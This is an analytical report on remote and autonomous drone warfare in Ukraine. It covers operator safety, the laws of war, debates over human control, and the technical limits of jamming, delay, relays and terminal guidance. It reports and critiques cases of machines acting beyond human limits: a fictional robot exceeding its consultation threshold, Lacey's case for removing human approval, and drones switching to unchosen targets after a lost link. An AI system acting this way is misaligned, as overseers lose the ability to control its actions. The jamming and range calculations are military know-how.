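The company's total also doesn't show how far away the remote pilots were. The two kills from about 500 kilometres away in April were real interceptions, but a "remote" pilot may often be much closer. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Shoots Down Russian Drones From Miles Away* (2026) reports Wild Hornets' estimate that remote control widens the area one unit can cover from about 20 kilometres to up to 100. In July, Wild Hornets still listed the 2,000-kilometre demonstration separately from its combat results.

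### The people who stay

A satellite link protects the Zozulia's pilots by letting them work away from the launch site. A launch crew assembles the drones, arms them, lifts them onto a catapult and then shelters in a dugout. One crew member, who goes by Honey Badger, spent years flying smaller drones much closer to the front and told Farrell that working at a distance was a lot easier. His safety comes mainly from the drone's long range, which allows the launch site to be farther from the front.

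Vampires need people nearby between flights to change batteries and load bombs or cargo. A remote Sting pilot connects to a ground station in the area where the enemy drone is flying, so someone has to set up that station and prepare the interceptors. Fibre-optic crews have the most difficulty moving back, because a cable connects the drone to a control station that must be within cable range. Fibre-optic drones now make up 70 percent of those that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). In principle, the control station could send the picture over the internet to a distant pilot, but someone would still have to set up the equipment and launch the drone.

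If the pilot of a three-person FPV team moves back and the other two keep working as before, a strike on their position endangers two people instead of three. Moving the pilot reduces the total risk without shifting any of it to the other two.

That changes if the two have to spend longer outside doing the pilot's share of the preparation, or if commanders fill the pilot's free time by adding launch sites. A unit that covers 100 kilometres instead of 20 may need several launch teams where it once had one. Its best pilot would be safer, but more soldiers would be working where the enemy is searching. The extra drones might save enough lives elsewhere to justify this, but someone should count the launch teams' casualties as well as the pilots'.

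Infantry can lose or gain, depending on how the operators retreat. If hunters force pilots with ordinary radio drones to move back, risk shifts to the soldiers in forward positions, who have less protection overhead and may get fewer supplies. Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka told FPRI that Russian forces made some of their advances after the brigades could no longer resupply their infantry or drone positions.

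Orion uses satellite-controlled Vampire drones to carry food and water across the Oskil River, near Kupiansk, a job that previously required someone to drive a vehicle under fire. The drones keep the infantry supplied without putting a driver in danger, although soldiers still have to leave cover to collect the cargo.

Engineers are trying to remove launch crews too. Wild Hornets said in April that a Sting launched from an uncrewed boat had shot down a Russian attack drone for the first time, according to Janes. People presumably loaded and serviced the boat beforehand, but they could do that in port.

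### An operator in a flat is still a target

A soldier who steers drones from a flat remains a combatant. Under the laws of war, the enemy may attack combatants far from the fighting, even while they are asleep, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A civilian who flies an attack drone loses protection from attack while doing so. The flat can also become a lawful target while the military uses it for operations.

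Civilians living near the pilots are still legally protected. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that binds both Russia and Ukraine, prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, such as choosing another weapon or time. Killing one pilot would hardly justify destroying an occupied apartment block, but a control centre full of pilots would be a more valuable target.

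The same treaty also requires defenders, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas. An army would struggle to justify putting a pilot in a hotel full of guests when an empty building would do. Even if it does, the attacker must still take the guests into account.

Wild Hornets released footage of an operator flying a Sting from a hotel. An internet connection there is much harder to pick out than an antenna in a field, but an informant or a careless video could reveal the address. A small FPV drone aimed at a dugout in a treeline mostly endangers the crew. To hit a hotel far behind the front, Russia would more likely use a missile or a large attack drone, which could kill people on several floors.

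Some cities are within FPV range. Kulish (2026) reported in *What's it like to fight against Rubicon, elite Russian drone unit* that a fibre-optic FPV drone flew over central Kharkiv on 1 December. Dozens of Russian FPVs had entered the city in the preceding days, hitting buses, cars and buildings. A Ukrainian air defence officer linked the surge to Rubicon's arrival nearby and said the attacks were meant to intimidate civilians. Deliberately attacking civilians is illegal whether or not any operators are in the city. But a pilot who moves from a treeline to a flat in Kharkiv would still be within reach of the same weapons, and would also be surrounded by civilian neighbours.

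Working from abroad, as the pilot of the 2,000-kilometre flight apparently did, creates problems for the host state if it is neutral. Under the traditional law of neutrality, it should not let either side use its territory as a base for attacks, and a Russian strike on a pilot there would bring the war to it.

### Which operators are safer now

Pilots who leave the launch of a satellite-controlled Vampire or a long-range strike drone to a separate crew have probably gained the most safety. Many would otherwise work where Rubicon hunts drone pilots, and the enemy can no longer find them by finding the launch site. An Orion officer calls this "effectively 100% protection", which is too strong for anyone within missile range. Neither army publishes pilot deaths by distance from the front, so the evidence is limited to how the system works and what the units report.

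Remote interceptor pilots have the best record of routine use, but they may have gained less safety from moving back than other operators. More than 950 of the 1,000 kills were in the Kyiv sector and the Odesa region, which are mostly beyond the range of ordinary FPV drones. Moving pilots away from launch sites is still worthwhile because the sites attract Russian strikes and interceptors can explode by accident.

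There is little sign that most pilots of FPVs or small reconnaissance drones are safer. Skelia's system may help some of them, but Orion is still testing long-distance control of Mavics, the small quadcopters many units use for scouting. Until such control is common, Mavic pilots have to stay close enough for Rubicon to find them.

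## Rival views of what distance does to human control

A pilot who flies a drone from a distant flat is usually safer than one in a treeline, but people disagree about whether distance also gives the pilot more control over whom the drone kills. Some think it does, because a safe operator can take more time. Others think it leaves the operator watching while software makes the decisions. Some military researchers would rather have commanders set limits before a mission than supervise every act, and some strategists expect any army that waits for human approval to lose.

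### Distance can improve control

This argument comes mostly from the American drone campaigns in Afghanistan, Pakistan and Yemen. Michael Lewis, a law professor who had flown F-14 fighters for the US Navy, made much of it around 2013 in the Federalist Society's *Clearing the Air*. With two premises that other supporters add, about self-defence and recordings, it goes like this:

1. A remote crew has time. A Reaper can fly for more than 20 hours without refuelling, and a couple of drones can follow a suspect for days or weeks.
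2. More people can check the decision. Senior officers see the same video as the crew and can consult lawyers and intelligence officers before approving a strike.
3. Nobody is shooting at the crew, so they never have to fire to save themselves.
4. The drone's video leaves a record that investigators can study afterwards.

*Rights, Wrongs and Drones*, an article in the Royal Air Force's journal, describes such a crew at a bank of screens, watching one man whom several intelligence sources had identified. Desperado Philosophy's *Moral Predators*, a critical blog post, attributes the point about recordings to the philosopher Bradley Strawser. Strawser's wider claim, quoted in First Things' *Drone Use Is or at Least Can Be Moral* (2012), is that drones can be morally preferable if they are more discriminate than weapons that put their operators at greater risk.

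Lewis also rejected a UN investigator's warning that remote killing could breed a "Playstation" mentality. He wrote that crews watch a man eat with his friends and play with his children, then zoom in on the bodies after killing him. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on people who direct swarms of machines, agrees that physical distance does not reliably create emotional distance, but warns that a constant flow of information can inflate an operator's "illusion of control". Days of video may make a crew surer of a target than they should be.

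Lewis's best evidence is a fall in civilian deaths. According to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, civilians made up about one in five of the people killed by drones in 2008–2011, but fewer than one in 25 of those killed in Pakistan between January 2012 and November 2013. But the crews were just as far away in both periods, so although distance allowed a careful procedure, commanders still had to adopt one. Lewis himself credits changes in targeting, such as striking vehicles on remote roads instead of family compounds.

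The main objection is that these crews worked in unusually easy conditions. Lewis notes that the coalition had lost no fixed-wing aircraft to enemy fire in Afghanistan. A Ukrainian FPV pilot, by contrast, has minutes of battery life and is unlikely to have a lawyer present. Even over Pakistan and Yemen, crews sometimes missed what was happening just outside the camera's view. After a first missile, they kept the camera zoomed in to see whether the target was dead, and a second missile then hit rescuers they had not seen approaching.

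Legal advice can also restrain strikes less than it appears to. A lawyer who advised on strikes from relative safety described in War on the Rocks providing "a cloak of legality" for someone else's decision. Safety doesn't always remove the pressure to shoot, either. According to a note in Lewis's article, drone crews could often fire at their own discretion when allied troops were under direct attack, and protecting infantry is a large part of Ukrainian pilots' work.

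Lewis replies that the military worked out why the rescuers had died and wrote new procedures. For Ukraine, the fair comparison is between a distant pilot and the same pilot in a dugout, who also has no lawyer and may be under fire. That is a good answer as long as the link works equally well from both places.

### Distance erodes control

No single author makes the whole of the opposite case. Put together, it has four premises:

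1. The farther away the operator is, the more the weapon depends on a link that jamming or delay can spoil.
2. A weapon that gives up whenever it loses its link is of little use in war, so armies will have software take over.
3. The people who remain will have too many decisions to check, too little time, or too little understanding of the machine to judge them.
4. A country that risks few of its own people pays less attention to its wars, so its citizens lose control of them too.

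Many supporters of autonomous weapons would accept the premises about links and software. The point about supervision matters most to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 270 organisations that wants a treaty to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The coalition objects to any weapon that reduces a person to "a data point for killing". The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network's *Statement to informal exchanges on AI MD* (2026) argues that automation bias and time pressure undermine human decisions even when a person nominally oversees the machine.

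In *Ghost in the Machine*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, Michael Ferguson warns of a "spectator war" in which most of the forces a country sends cannot empathise with the people they kill. He expects such wars to be easier to start, harder to finish and just as messy. One of his examples is Somalia, where the United States launched at least 108 air strikes between 2017 and 2019 and then moved its troops out in late 2020, with little public discussion of either. He also thinks civilians may suffer more, because an enemy that can't reach the operators will look for people it can reach.

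The campaign wants people to keep control over the use of force, but Ferguson doubts that a human in the loop makes war ethical, even if communications links never fail. He calls that assumption a "puzzling leap of faith," since people decided, after due consideration, to firebomb Tokyo.

Some of his evidence also supports the opposing view. He cites the massacres at My Lai in Vietnam and Haditha in Iraq to show how people who cannot strike back at a hidden enemy may turn on civilians. But the killers were soldiers on the ground who had lost friends to mines, snipers or roadside bombs, and a remote operator avoids those conditions.

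Critics of this argument usually object that the loss of human control comes from autonomy rather than distance, since a distant pilot with a good link can steer until impact.

The reply is that distance leaves fewer alternatives to autonomy. A crew near the front can switch to a fibre-optic cable and keep steering. A distant pilot must rely on a satellite or internet connection for most of the way. If that connection drops, the machine either abandons the attack or continues on its own. Distance makes that choice harder to avoid, though it doesn't directly cause autonomy.

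### Control through command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that the demand for constant supervision is a mistake. They describe meaningful human control as an operator directly overseeing a machine and being able to intervene, and they would replace it with something closer to how an officer directs a subordinate. Under "mission command", a practice that began in the Prussian army, the commander explains the purpose of an operation, its limits and how much risk to accept, and subordinates work out how to do it. They credit Devitt (2023) with introducing the term "meaningful human command". Devitt's version used directives written in advance, modelled on those patients leave for their doctors.

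The argument has four premises:

1. An enemy will attack any link that a supervisor depends on, so control that needs a constant link will fail in combat.
2. Consulting a person at every step wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful.
3. Armies already hold commanders responsible for subordinates whom they do not watch.
4. A machine can take an order that sets out a purpose and limits, and can act within them.

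The argument depends mostly on its last premise, and the paper's only worked case for that premise is a fictional one about an unarmed robot. A commander sends the robot to take an unconscious soldier to hospital along a partly hidden route. The robot must put concealment before speed, and if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, it must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent and needs no permission. Then it meets a fallen tree. The detour would add 7 percent, so the robot messages the commander, but the message doesn't get through. The robot takes the detour anyway, and the commander finds out partway through and approves.

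The robot went past the point at which it was supposed to consult a person because the link had failed. On an hour's journey, the limit would be three extra minutes and the detour would take about four, so most commanders would still be pleased with the robot. The same behaviour would be alarming if the robot were armed and the limit were the edge of a village.

Hepworth and colleagues also rely too heavily on their story. Another researcher had earlier answered "yes and no" to whether machines could meet four principles of mission command: shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues change all four answers to "yes", with some qualifications, largely because the robot in their story meets the principles. They leave mutual trust at "no" and accept that building dependable limits into a machine is an unsolved technical and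 governance problem.

Campaigners object that a chain of command is not enough. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told government delegates in March that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over the weapon. The campaign disagrees most sharply with Hepworth and colleagues about prediction. It says people must adequately understand a weapon's effects where they use it, and that this depends partly on the weapon being predictable. Hepworth and colleagues think it may be impossible to predict everything the machine will do, and do not try to. They want to shape its choices with constraints and preferences, and to give commanders enough training with it to learn its limitations.

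They reply that responsibility does not disappear, because a series of human decisions always precedes a weapon's deployment. They could add that human subordinates also exceed their orders when the radio fails. Tracing those decisions identifies someone to answer for a strike, but that person may have had little idea that it would happen. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (2026) notes growing agreement that people can exercise judgment before deployment, but argues that there must still be some minimum of human agency. It is hard to say where that minimum lies for a machine that may override its limits when no operator responds.

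### Human approval will lose wars

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, goes much further in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity’s Last Order* (2026). He writes that any military that keeps people in the loop, or even on the loop, "will lose". His premises are:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people, will probably arrive by 2035. If it does not, a version specialised for war will.
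2. Millions of software agents and drones will then fight faster than anyone can follow.
3. An army that slows its machines so that a person can intervene will be destroyed while it waits.
4. People can still shape the fighting by writing the commander's intent beforehand, in a document that may run to tens of thousands of pages.

That document would be the last order anyone gave the machines. It would also have to include the moral limits, because Lacey expects the system to carry out its orders without any moral concerns of its own. This resembles meaningful human command. The large difference is that the evacuation robot tries to consult its commander when it reaches a limit, whereas Lacey's machines would answer only to other machines until the opening battles were over.

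He makes exceptions. He writes that humans must keep the decision to start a war, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear wars. But he also wants machines to defend themselves without permission if an enemy attacks first. A machine would then have to judge whether an attack had begun, and a false alarm could fool it too.

Lacey's examples from current wars are weaker evidence than they look. He credits AI with helping the United States plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes on Iran in 38 days, about one every four minutes. Many officers working in parallel could review targets at that rate. He also cites reports that an Israeli system, Lavender, found targets so quickly that commanders had only 20 seconds to decide on each. That pressure came from the number of targets on the list, and an army can relieve it by adding reviewers or making fewer strikes. His argument is much stronger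 for defence against a swarm or a missile that will arrive in seconds, because extra reviewers would not help.

The main objection is that a fast weapon is useless if its own side can't trust it. In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Paul Scharre recalls that the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. After the second shootdown, the military effectively took the Patriot offline for the rest of the invasion of Iraq. Scharre wants the military to adopt AI faster, but with rules that make weapons work as their users intend.

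Lacey could reply that people were in the loop both times and did not prevent the mistakes. That is true, and it counts against any scheme that relies on an operator pressing "approve". But Scharre argues that automation had helped leave the operators without a proper understanding of the system, and removing them would not fix that. Lacey concedes that AGI may be brittle when it meets something outside its training. He would keep a well-trained human force in case that happens, but by his account the decisive battles might already be over.

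### What the public accepts

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones and fell as the AI needed less human involvement. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was rated least appropriate in every country.

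Even so, most countries were not clearly against it. Only Britain's average, 3.89 on a scale from 1 to 7, fell below the midpoint of 4. The question described a defence system, and people might have been less willing to accept one that goes out looking for targets. People who rejected lethal autonomy on principle were less supportive of this system, but not of military AI in general. Jungherr and colleagues did not ask about operator distance, so we can't tell from the survey whether people would mind a pilot 1,000 kilometres away who still chooses every target.

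### Three factual questions

Much of this disagreement is about values, such as whether a machine should ever choose whom to kill, but the four positions also depend on facts that people could check.

Lewis's crews kept control because their links worked. A distant operator can go on making the decisions if long links usually survive jamming, or if armies are willing to let a drone abandon its attack when the link fails. Otherwise, moving the operator back will tend to move decisions into the machine, whatever the official policy is. Records of how often remote missions lose contact, and what the machine does next, would help show whether distance forces autonomy.

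Distant operators may judge better because safety makes them calmer, or worse because a narrow view of the scene and long shifts make them miss things. Comparing a Reaper drone crew with a frightened infantryman cannot isolate the effect of distance, because the crew also has more time, more staff and a different job. A fair test would give near and distant operators the same task, information and deadline.

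Both Lacey's view and the case for meaningful human command depend on limits set beforehand holding in combat. For that to happen, machines must obey their limits when they lose contact with their operators, and the limits must still make sense by then. A weapon can stay inside its assigned area and still kill the wrong people if a bus drives in after the commander has drawn the boundary.

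## How distance weakens the link between operator and weapon

An operator who steers a drone needs a two-way link to receive the picture and send commands. As the operator moves away, a direct radio link gets worse, the curve of the Earth can block it, and a jammer close to the weapon gains an advantage. A satellite can carry the link farther, but one in a high orbit adds delay. Engineers can work around each problem. Some solutions keep a person steering, while others hand the last part of the attack, or all of it, to software.

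### The radio horizon

Drone radios mostly use frequencies that travel in nearly straight lines, so the ground eventually blocks them. OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives the standard formula, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres:

range in kilometres ≈ 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downward, so they reach a little past the visible horizon. ATIS's telecommunications glossary entry *radio horizon range (RHR)* accounts for this by treating the Earth's radius as a third larger than it is.

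On flat ground, an operator with a 10-metre mast can reach a ground robot with a one-metre-high antenna up to about 17 kilometres away, and a drone flying at 100 metres up to about 54 kilometres away. Trees and hills shorten both distances. Quadrupling the mast's height to 40 metres extends the robot's range only to about 30 kilometres, and the enemy can see a mast that tall from a long way off.

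An attack drone also has to come down to hit anything on the ground, and when it drops below the radio horizon, the operator loses the picture just as it shows the target most clearly. If the mast is 20 kilometres away, this happens at a height of about three metres. At 30 kilometres it happens at 17 metres, and at 40 kilometres at 43 metres.

Russia has responded by fitting machine vision to the Molniya, a cheap strike drone made of foam and plywood. The system is meant to keep guiding the drone when it loses the radio link at low altitude, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine Vision Tracking*. In this case, distance shifts only the last few seconds of the attack from the operator to the machine.

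### Jamming

A jammer drowns out the signal at the receiver. *EW 102*, an electronic warfare textbook, stresses that the receiver is the only part of a link anyone can jam. A remotely operated drone has a receiver for commands, and its ground station has another for video, so a jammer may cut one link and leave the other working.

In free space, a signal's power falls with the square of the distance it travels. U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare*, a set of teaching slides, uses this to compare the two signals that reach a receiver. If all the antennas are equally good, the comparison for the drone's command receiver is:

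jamming ÷ signal = (jammer power ÷ operator power) × (operator distance ÷ jammer distance)²

Suppose a 10-watt jammer is two kilometres from the drone and the operator transmits at one watt. If the operator is five kilometres from the drone, the jamming that reaches it is 62.5 times as strong as the operator's signal. At 20 kilometres, the jamming is 1,000 times as strong as the signal.

Whether that cuts the link depends on the receiver. In one of the Academy's exercises, a missile's receiver keeps working as long as the radio signal is at least 6 percent as strong as the jamming. With that receiver, the operator in the example would already have lost control at five kilometres and would need to come within about 2.6 kilometres to regain it.

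Improving the radio can do more to protect the link than shortening the distance. Some military radios hop between frequencies, in one case 111 times a second, so the jammer has to keep finding the signal. Others spread the signal over a wide band, which forces the jammer to spread its power too. If these methods raised the receiver's tolerance of jamming a hundredfold, the operator could work from about 26 kilometres away. JED's *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links* (2022), a trade-journal article, attributes most of the improvement in both communications and jamming to better antennas.

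The video link behaves differently because its receiver is with the operator. Suppose the jammer is two kilometres beyond the drone, in line with the operator, and the drone also transmits at one watt. When the operator is five kilometres from the drone, the jamming at the ground station is about five times as strong as the video. At 20 kilometres it is only about eight times as strong, because the operator has also moved away from the jammer. The missile's receiver could tolerate either level. An operator may therefore continue to watch an attack after losing the ability to change it.

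### Delay

A geostationary satellite stays above the same point on the equator at an altitude of 35,786 kilometres. When an operator controls a drone through one, the video travels up to the satellite and down to the operator, and the command makes the same trip in reverse. At the speed of light, the round trip takes about 0.48 seconds, in which a drone flying at 30 metres a second travels 14 metres. Orbital Radar, a satellite-tracking site, puts real delays at 0.6 to 0.7 seconds, or about 20 metres of flight. The operator's reaction time adds to this delay.

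An operator attacking a building can allow for signal delay. A truck crossing the view at 15 metres a second is harder to hit, because in half a second it has moved 7.5 metres and its driver may have braked. Delay is also one reason Predator pilots in Nevada left take-off and landing to a crew near the runway.

Delay can degrade control out of proportion to its length. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) reports tests in which software used delayed video to keep a remotely driven vehicle in its lane, with 30 runs at each setting. The vehicle drifted more as the delay grew, and it became much less stable when the researchers also delayed the commands. Using software instead of a driver isolated the effect of the delay, but the results don't show how well a practised person could compensate.

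Satellites in low orbit nearly remove the problem of delay. *A Vertical Look at UAV Connectivity in the Wild* (2026) tested a drone that carried both a Starlink terminal and a mobile-phone connection. Of Starlink's round trips, 95 percent took less than 50 milliseconds, the time a drone flying at 30 metres per second takes to travel 1.5 metres. The satellite link was also faster than the mobile network. Ground cables would add to the delay for an operator on another continent, but delay is no longer a good general reason for giving software the controls.

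### Relays

The distances in the radio formulas are measured from the last antenna before the weapon, not from the operator. A relay can put that antenna close to the weapon while the operator stays far away.

Russia now relays signals from drone to drone to reach Kyiv. *Very difficult to defeat* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes a strike on a business centre there by a Geran-5, a jet-powered member of the Shahed family. Russia released footage of the strike on 29 September. A second jet-powered drone circled above at nearly three kilometres, filming the attack and relaying the signal. Both drones belonged to a mesh network, in which every radio can pass on messages for the others. The chain of radios starts at ground stations near the front or along the Russian and Belarusian borders and continues from drone to drone.

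A relay three kilometres up has a radio horizon of about 240 kilometres to a 10-metre mast, so the curve of the Earth is no longer the main limit. The relay also helps against jamming. With the same hypothetical jammer two kilometres from the attacking drone, the jamming signal reaching the drone is 22.5 times as strong as the control signal from a one-watt relay three kilometres away, compared with 1,000 times for an operator transmitting directly from 20 kilometres. Kyiv's real jammers will differ, but this helps explain how someone could steer a drone into a city with many jammers.

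Mesh networks are also hard to break by shooting down drones. In Euromaidan Press' *For first time, Russia merged two separate drone types*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser known as "Flash", describes how messages route around a missing drone. He thinks the remaining drones could still relay messages if Ukraine destroyed 80 percent of them. Much of what the public knows about these drones comes from him.

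Smaller drones can use a similar method. The Institute for the Study of War describes a Russian "mothership" drone, the RD-8, that carries two first-person-view (FPV) drones and reportedly operates at ranges of up to 150 kilometres over radio, Starlink or a mobile network.

The relays are the main weakness, because they have to transmit. Ukraine located several ground stations in Belarus from their radio emissions and eliminated them, according to DroneXL (2026), although officials did not explain how. An aircraft also can't attack while it circles as a relay. Each extra hop can delay the video, which the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua considers a problem for hitting fast-moving targets. However, bne IntelliNews' *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios* reports that operators can still redirect the older, propeller-driven Geran-2 onto vehicles and trains.

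### Fibre-optic cable

A fibre-optic cable solves the horizon, jamming and delay problems within its reach. The operator keeps the picture when the drone flies behind a hill or into a shed, radio jammers cannot disrupt the link because it does not use radio, and a signal crosses 20 kilometres of fibre in a tenth of a millisecond.

But the drone has to carry the cable, which reduces how much explosive it can carry and how long it can fly. The cable can also snag or break, though UNITED24 Media's *Russia Integrates Chinese Mesh Modems into V2U Strike Drones* mentions a version strengthened with Kevlar. An army that relies on fibre also has to buy large amounts of it. The same article reports that Chinese exports of fibre-optic cable to Russia had grown nearly tenfold by August 2025.

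A fibre-optic link protects human control best in heavy jamming, but only if an army is willing to keep people, or at least their equipment, near the front.

### Satellite internet

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, gives a drone a fast link almost anywhere SpaceX allows. Its terminals switch between thousands of moving satellites. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Starlink-enabled drones hitting the rear*, blocking a terminal requires a strong jamming signal very close to it. Electronic warfare crews have also tried jamming the satellite navigation receiver that the terminal relies on.

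The link still fails occasionally. *Experimental Evaluation of a UAV-Mounted LEO Satellite Backhaul for Emergency Connectivity* (2026) reports that a drone-mounted terminal had to change satellites often and sometimes lost its connection at high speed. During a weapon's dive, a gap that would only disrupt a video call can last through the whole period in which an operator might have cancelled the attack.

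Dependence on one company is a larger problem. Ukrainska Pravda writes that SpaceX shut down the boats' Starlink terminals partway through one of Ukraine's first naval drone attacks because Musk feared escalation. Musk has said that the service was never active in the area and that he refused a request to turn it on. Either way, he had a veto over the operation. SpaceX also blocks Starlink over Russia, so Ukraine cannot use it to steer drones there. In July 2025, a software failure took the whole network down for about two and a half hours.

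Russia had no permission to use Starlink but obtained terminals through buyers in other countries and put them on drones. Early in 2026, SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry set out to stop this, first by disconnecting any terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour for more than two minutes. Russian drones then had to either lose the link or fly slowly, which made them easier to shoot down.

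The speed limit also affected some of Ukraine's own bombers and mid-range drones. Its naval drones cruise at about 45 kilometres an hour and its ground robots are slower, so both could keep operating. The limit was a stopgap while Ukraine registered its terminals, and in early February SpaceX blocked unauthorised ones. DroneXL, relaying a report in The Telegraph, describes Russian operators climbing trees and fixing equipment to lamp posts to keep control when their connections dropped. Others switched to mesh radios. Losing the long-distance link put the operators who climbed trees back within the enemy's sight.

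A satellite link can give a distant operator excellent control, but a third party can cut the link to thousands of drones at once. An army that expects this has good reason to put a backup on board, which may be software that finishes the attack without the operator.

### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance needs a link only until the operator has chosen a target. The operator marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows it from frame to frame and steers the drone into it, even if a jammer then cuts the link.

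Homing software is now ordinary equipment. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) reports that every mass-produced version of the Molniya drone has a basic form of it. The Molniya initially cost about $300, compared with roughly $50,000 for the Lancet, an older Russian loitering munition. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets in September 2025. Ukraine uses similar software for the last part of a flight. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian AI typically handled single functions like this one, rather than the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking a target.

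The Molniya's software is also crude. It follows a moving object that stands out from the background, but it cannot tell a tank from a tractor. Its designers left out object recognition to keep it cheap and robust. The operator exercises judgement only when choosing the target, and the software can then lose track of that target.

Outsiders have difficulty telling when software has taken over. A Lancet operator told an interviewer that he could switch on an aid that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But when the manufacturer publicised a Lancet strike on a Ukrainian naval drone, Ukrainian specialists who studied the video told CSIS that the flight path looked more like manual steering.

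### An attack in which the link drops

In a hypothetical attack by a Molniya that works as CSIS describes, the operator is 30 kilometres from the target, with a direct radio link and a 10-metre mast. The drone flies at 100 metres altitude and 30 metres a second toward a military truck on a road. It starts to dive 400 metres short of the truck, about 14 seconds before impact.

| Time before impact | What happens | What the operator can know | What the operator can decide | What the operator can stop |
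|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | Both links work and the truck comes into view | Where the truck is and what is near it, but not who is inside | Whether to attack, and which vehicle | The whole attack, by turning away |
| 20 seconds | The operator locks the software on to the truck | Which vehicle the software is following | Whether to keep that target or pick another | The attack, by cancelling the lock |
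| 10 seconds | A jammer near the road cuts the commands, but video still arrives | That a bus is pulling out beside the truck | Nothing about this drone | Nothing |
| 5 seconds | The software switches from the truck to the bus | That the drone is heading for the wrong vehicle | Nothing about this drone | Nothing |
| 2 seconds | The drone drops below 17 metres and the video cuts out | Only what the last frame showed | Nothing about this drone | Nothing |
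| After impact | The drone is gone | Nothing more until another drone takes a look | Whether to send another drone | Only a further attack |

The operator chose to attack the truck. The software switched to the bus without identifying either vehicle. Someone, possibly an engineer who never saw the road, had decided long before the flight that the drone should continue if it stopped receiving commands.

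The drone is still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, because an operator selected the target and the software wasn't supposed to add another. That classification would not protect the passengers on the bus, whom nobody had selected.

The designers could instead make the drone climb away or crash in a field when it stops receiving commands, and the bus would survive. But every jammer along the road would then defeat every drone, including those aimed at a lone tank in an open field, so an army at war is unlikely to choose that setting for all its drones. The army could let a drone continue only if the link fails in the last three seconds, or require it to break off near a village. Either rule would leave a person with more control without a better radio, provided the commander knew which setting was on.

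A cable or a nearby relay might have kept commands reaching the drone, and the operator would have had about five seconds to notice the mistake and turn it away. FPV pilots routinely make such corrections, even in so short a time.

### Russia's V2U

According to Ukrainian intelligence, the V2U drone searches for targets itself. It is small and electric, carries a warhead of about three kilograms, cruises at 60 kilometres an hour and can fly for up to an hour. It navigates without satellites by comparing its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

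Early V2Us had a modem for the mobile-phone network, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone* explains that an operator could take over and fly them manually. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had these modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no means of communicating with an operator. Nobody could have called back one of these later drones after launch, and for up to an hour a commander might have known its search area but not its target.

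By February 2026 Beskrestnov had found a V2U with a Chinese mesh modem, like those on other Russian drones. An operator could apparently steer that version, at least while other radios were in range. One recovered drone is not enough to tell how many V2Us have the modem, or whether an operator is using it on a given flight.

CSIS concludes that Russia has likely used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The missing modems are strong evidence that some V2Us attacked without an operator, but they don't prove that the software chose the targets, since a planner could have loaded a target's location or picture beforehand. CSIS also describes seven V2Us in May 2025 that left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. This would be a clear example of software choosing targets, but V2Us were still carrying modems a month later, so an operator may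 have been able to intervene.

A year after that, V2Us attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). Those strikes are weaker evidence of target selection, because a petrol station doesn't move and a person could easily have picked it in advance. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* notes that it is unclear what Russia trained the drone to attack, so outsiders can't judge how well its targeting works.

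The V2U can very likely navigate alone, and some have probably selected their own targets. Nobody has published records that show how often this has happened.

### Other autonomous weapons in 2026

Beskrestnov said in July that Russia had begun adding AI to ordinary Molniyas and would eventually do the same with Shaheds (NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026)). In September he still described AI target selection on Shaheds as a future development. However, Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* describes a new Shahed-type drone, the Geran-4, as already detecting and striking targets by itself. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless Frontliner means that the drone homes in on a target someone chose.

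Beskrestnov said in Kurs' *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling* that Ukraine has its own AI drone prototypes but has been unable to mass-produce them. Some Ukrainian developers are wary of the technology. One told the BBC in *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* that software might not be able to tell Ukrainian soldiers from Russian ones, since they may be wearing the same uniform. An operator with a working link could at least ask where friendly troops were.

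Ukraine may nevertheless have tested such a weapon first. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, about a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. Ten drones reportedly cut their own communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers with no person involved in the final decision. Kyiv has not confirmed the test and officially says it does not field such weapons.

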